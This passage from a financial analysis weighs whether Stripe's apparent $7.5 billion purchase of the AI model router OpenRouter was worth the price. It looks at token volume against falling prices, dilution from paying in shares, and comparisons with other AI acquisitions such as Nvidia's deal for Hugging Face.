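OpenRouter's volume has grown fast enough to offset most of these price falls. OpenRouter reports at least tenfold growth every year since its founding, and volume rose 29-fold in the year to late November 2026. At this autumn's slower pace, volume would grow about 14-fold in a year. That growth would barely offset a 13-fold fall in the average price, but it would raise revenue sevenfold if the price only halved.

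However, the average price customers pay can fall more slowly than Epoch AI's measure, which tracks the cost of the same performance, because customers often move to better models. In May 2025, OpenRouter's customers spent about $1 per million tokens, based on Sacra's estimate of spend and Menlo Ventures' token count. In July 2026, they spent about 93 cents. Over those 14 months, a 13-fold yearly fall would have cut the cost of the same performance about 20-fold. Customers seem to have used nearly all the saving to buy better models.

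The more recent trend is worse for OpenRouter. Its revenue per token fell by 44% to 66% between early spring and July, as customers moved to cheap Chinese models. If that decline continued for a year, the average price would fall roughly 4- to 13-fold. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that prices also fall at different rates for different kinds of work. The outcome therefore depends partly on what customers use the models for.

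According to Boyton, the most important open question about the deal is whether volume will grow faster than prices fall. He cites projections that inference costs will fall only 3- to 5-fold a year through 2027. If the average price fell fivefold while volume grew 14-fold, revenue would nearly triple, to about $450 million. The price Stripe agreed to pay would then be about 17 times revenue.

The autumn token figures are consistent with strong revenue growth but don't prove it. Weekly volume in late November was up to three times the August level. If revenue per token had halved since August, annualized revenue would be about $240 million, equivalent to growth of 14% a month. If revenue per token had fallen by two thirds, revenue would not have grown. A single cheap DeepSeek model handled almost a third of the November tokens, so a large fall in revenue per token is quite possible.

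### What the deal cost Stripe's shareholders

The $7.5 billion price of OpenRouter was 4.7% of Stripe's February valuation, which made it a large purchase but not one that could ruin the company. Boyton puts Stripe's free cash flow in 2025 at about $3.2 billion, so the price was a little over two years of free cash flow at that rate.

Stripe paid mostly in stock, according to Axios' *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*. The real cost of shares depends on what they are worth, whereas $1 billion in cash always costs $1 billion. For simplicity, assume that Stripe paid the full $7.5 billion in new shares at the February price. OpenRouter's owners would then hold about 4.5% of the combined company, and Stripe's existing shareholders would break even if OpenRouter was worth 4.7% of the rest of Stripe:

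| What Stripe is really worth | What OpenRouter must be worth if Stripe paid in shares | What it must be worth if Stripe paid in cash |
|---|---|---|
| $80 billion | $3.8 billion | $7.5 billion |
| $159 billion | $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| $318 billion | $15 billion | $7.5 billion |

Because Stripe paid in shares, the deal cost its existing shareholders less than the reported price if investors overvalue Stripe, and more if they undervalue it. OpenRouter's high multiple is less alarming than it would be in a cash deal because Stripe's shares also had a high price.

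Paying in shares could prove expensive if Stripe does well. Stripe told investors that its share price had compounded at 31% a year since a funding round ten years earlier. If the shares kept rising at that rate, $7.5 billion of them would be worth about $29 billion after five years. Stripe's shareholders would gain from the exchange only if OpenRouter were worth more than that by then.

Stripe's net revenue grew 41% in the first half of 2026. If that rate held for the whole year, net revenue would reach about $9.6 billion, and OpenRouter's revenue of $160 million would equal 1.7% of it. Stripe's shareholders gave up more than twice that percentage of their company, so they need OpenRouter to keep growing much faster than Stripe.

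Stripe could offset much of the dilution by using roughly one year's free cash flow to buy back $4 billion of shares. But it would then effectively be paying cash for that part of OpenRouter, and it would have to buy the shares at their price at the time.

### What was it worth to keep OpenRouter from a rival?

Stripe would have lost very little direct revenue if one of the other suitors Axios reported had bought OpenRouter and moved its payments elsewhere. Stripe's net revenue in 2025 was about 0.36% of the payments its customers generated. At that rate, it would earn less than $12 million a year from $3.2 billion of credit purchases by OpenRouter's customers.

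The larger danger was that another payments company could use OpenRouter to attract Stripe's AI customers. If there was a 20% chance that this would reduce Stripe's value by 5%, or about $8 billion, removing that risk was worth $1.6 billion, about a fifth of the price. If the chance was 5%, it was worth $400 million. Both probabilities are guesses, but they suggest that keeping rivals out can justify part of the price, but not most of it.

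Competition among buyers also makes overpaying more likely, because the company with the most optimistic forecast tends to bid the most. Stripe may have faced less of this risk than other buyers. Fintech Brainfood, a newsletter by Simon Taylor, points out that OpenRouter had run its billing on Stripe since January, so Stripe could see its revenue while negotiating. It is not known whether Stripe's negotiators used this data, and a serious buyer would normally see the accounts before signing anyway. Past revenue also doesn't show what OpenRouter will be able to charge in a few years, which is harder to judge.

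### How other AI deals compare

Two weeks after Stripe announced its purchase, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. That deal is the closest comparison because Hugging Face and OpenRouter both serve millions of developers and offer models from many competing companies. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, by Nvidia's chief executive (Huang, 2026), gives the price as exactly $12,930,300,000. The first six digits, 129303, are the number of the hugging face emoji in Unicode, the standard for encoding text, so Nvidia doesn't seem to have derived the price from a precise forecast.

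*Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times revenue, which implies revenue of about $150 million. Nvidia therefore agreed to pay almost twice as much as Stripe for each dollar of revenue. OpenRouter would look cheap by comparison if the two companies were growing at the same rate, but the multiples don't show how fast either is growing. Nvidia could also profit by selling more chips, because wider use of open models increases demand for them.

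Older deals also had high multiples. According to Boyton, Databricks paid about 65 times revenue for MosaicML, which helped companies train models, and Nvidia paid more than 100 times revenue for Run:ai, which makes software for managing AI chips. Both companies were still small, with revenue of about $20 million and $6.6 million respectively. Boyton notes that the buyers wanted their technology and staff, so revenue had little to do with the price.

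OpenRouter's multiple was thus normal for an AI acquisition, but buyers who share the same optimism about AI can all overpay.

### Skeptics and supporters

ftav, the newsletter of the Financial Times' Alphaville blog, makes the most pointed criticism. It compares OpenRouter to a supermarket for AI models and argues that a publicly traded buyer would have had to explain how owning it adds value. Stripe's letter mentions OpenRouter's token growth but gives no price, revenue or profit forecast. These omissions are a good reason to distrust the price, but they aren't evidence that it was too high. The Irish Times' *Stripe hits the acquisition trail* (2026) says that Stripe had mostly bought younger, cheaper companies before, and that growth by acquisition often disappoints. It also argues that the AI craze helped push up the price.

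Lex makes the best case for the price. He estimates that Stripe's recent acquisitions together cost 5% to 10% of its value, and considers this a small sacrifice for a stake in an economy run partly by software agents. He compares the deal with Facebook's purchases of Instagram, for 1.5% of its equity, and WhatsApp, for 11%. OpenRouter's 4.7% falls between them. But Lex chose two of the industry's best-known successes, and a fair comparison would include expensive acquisitions that failed. He also runs a venture fund that invests in the same idea. Casado thinks OpenRouter is "just scratching the surface of its potential", but he works for one of the investors that sold it.

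The two sides disagree mainly about whether OpenRouter's position between businesses and models will be worth much more than the fees it earns now. Albergotti calls the price "hefty" but thinks Stripe can accept low margins on routing because it can earn money from billing, tax, fraud prevention and perhaps lending. If he is right, OpenRouter's revenue multiple matters less than how much other business it brings to Stripe.

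To earn $750 million a year from payments alone, Stripe would need about $420 billion of additional payment volume at its 2025 rates, or 22% of its 2025 total. Stripe added slightly more than that in 2025 without OpenRouter, so the amount is not absurd, but OpenRouter would have to attract payments that Stripe would not have won anyway. Revenue from billing and lending could reduce the volume needed. Stripe had not launched a combined product when the deal closed, so there is no evidence yet that routing brings in customers Stripe would otherwise have missed.

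The case based on fees has more evidence. Token volume has grown fast enough that spend could rise ninefold within a few years, even as token prices fall. The 5% fee looks harder to sustain, because large customers can negotiate it down and several competitors don't need to make money from routing. Stripe's price was a gamble that could realistically pay off, but only if the fee stays close to 5%.
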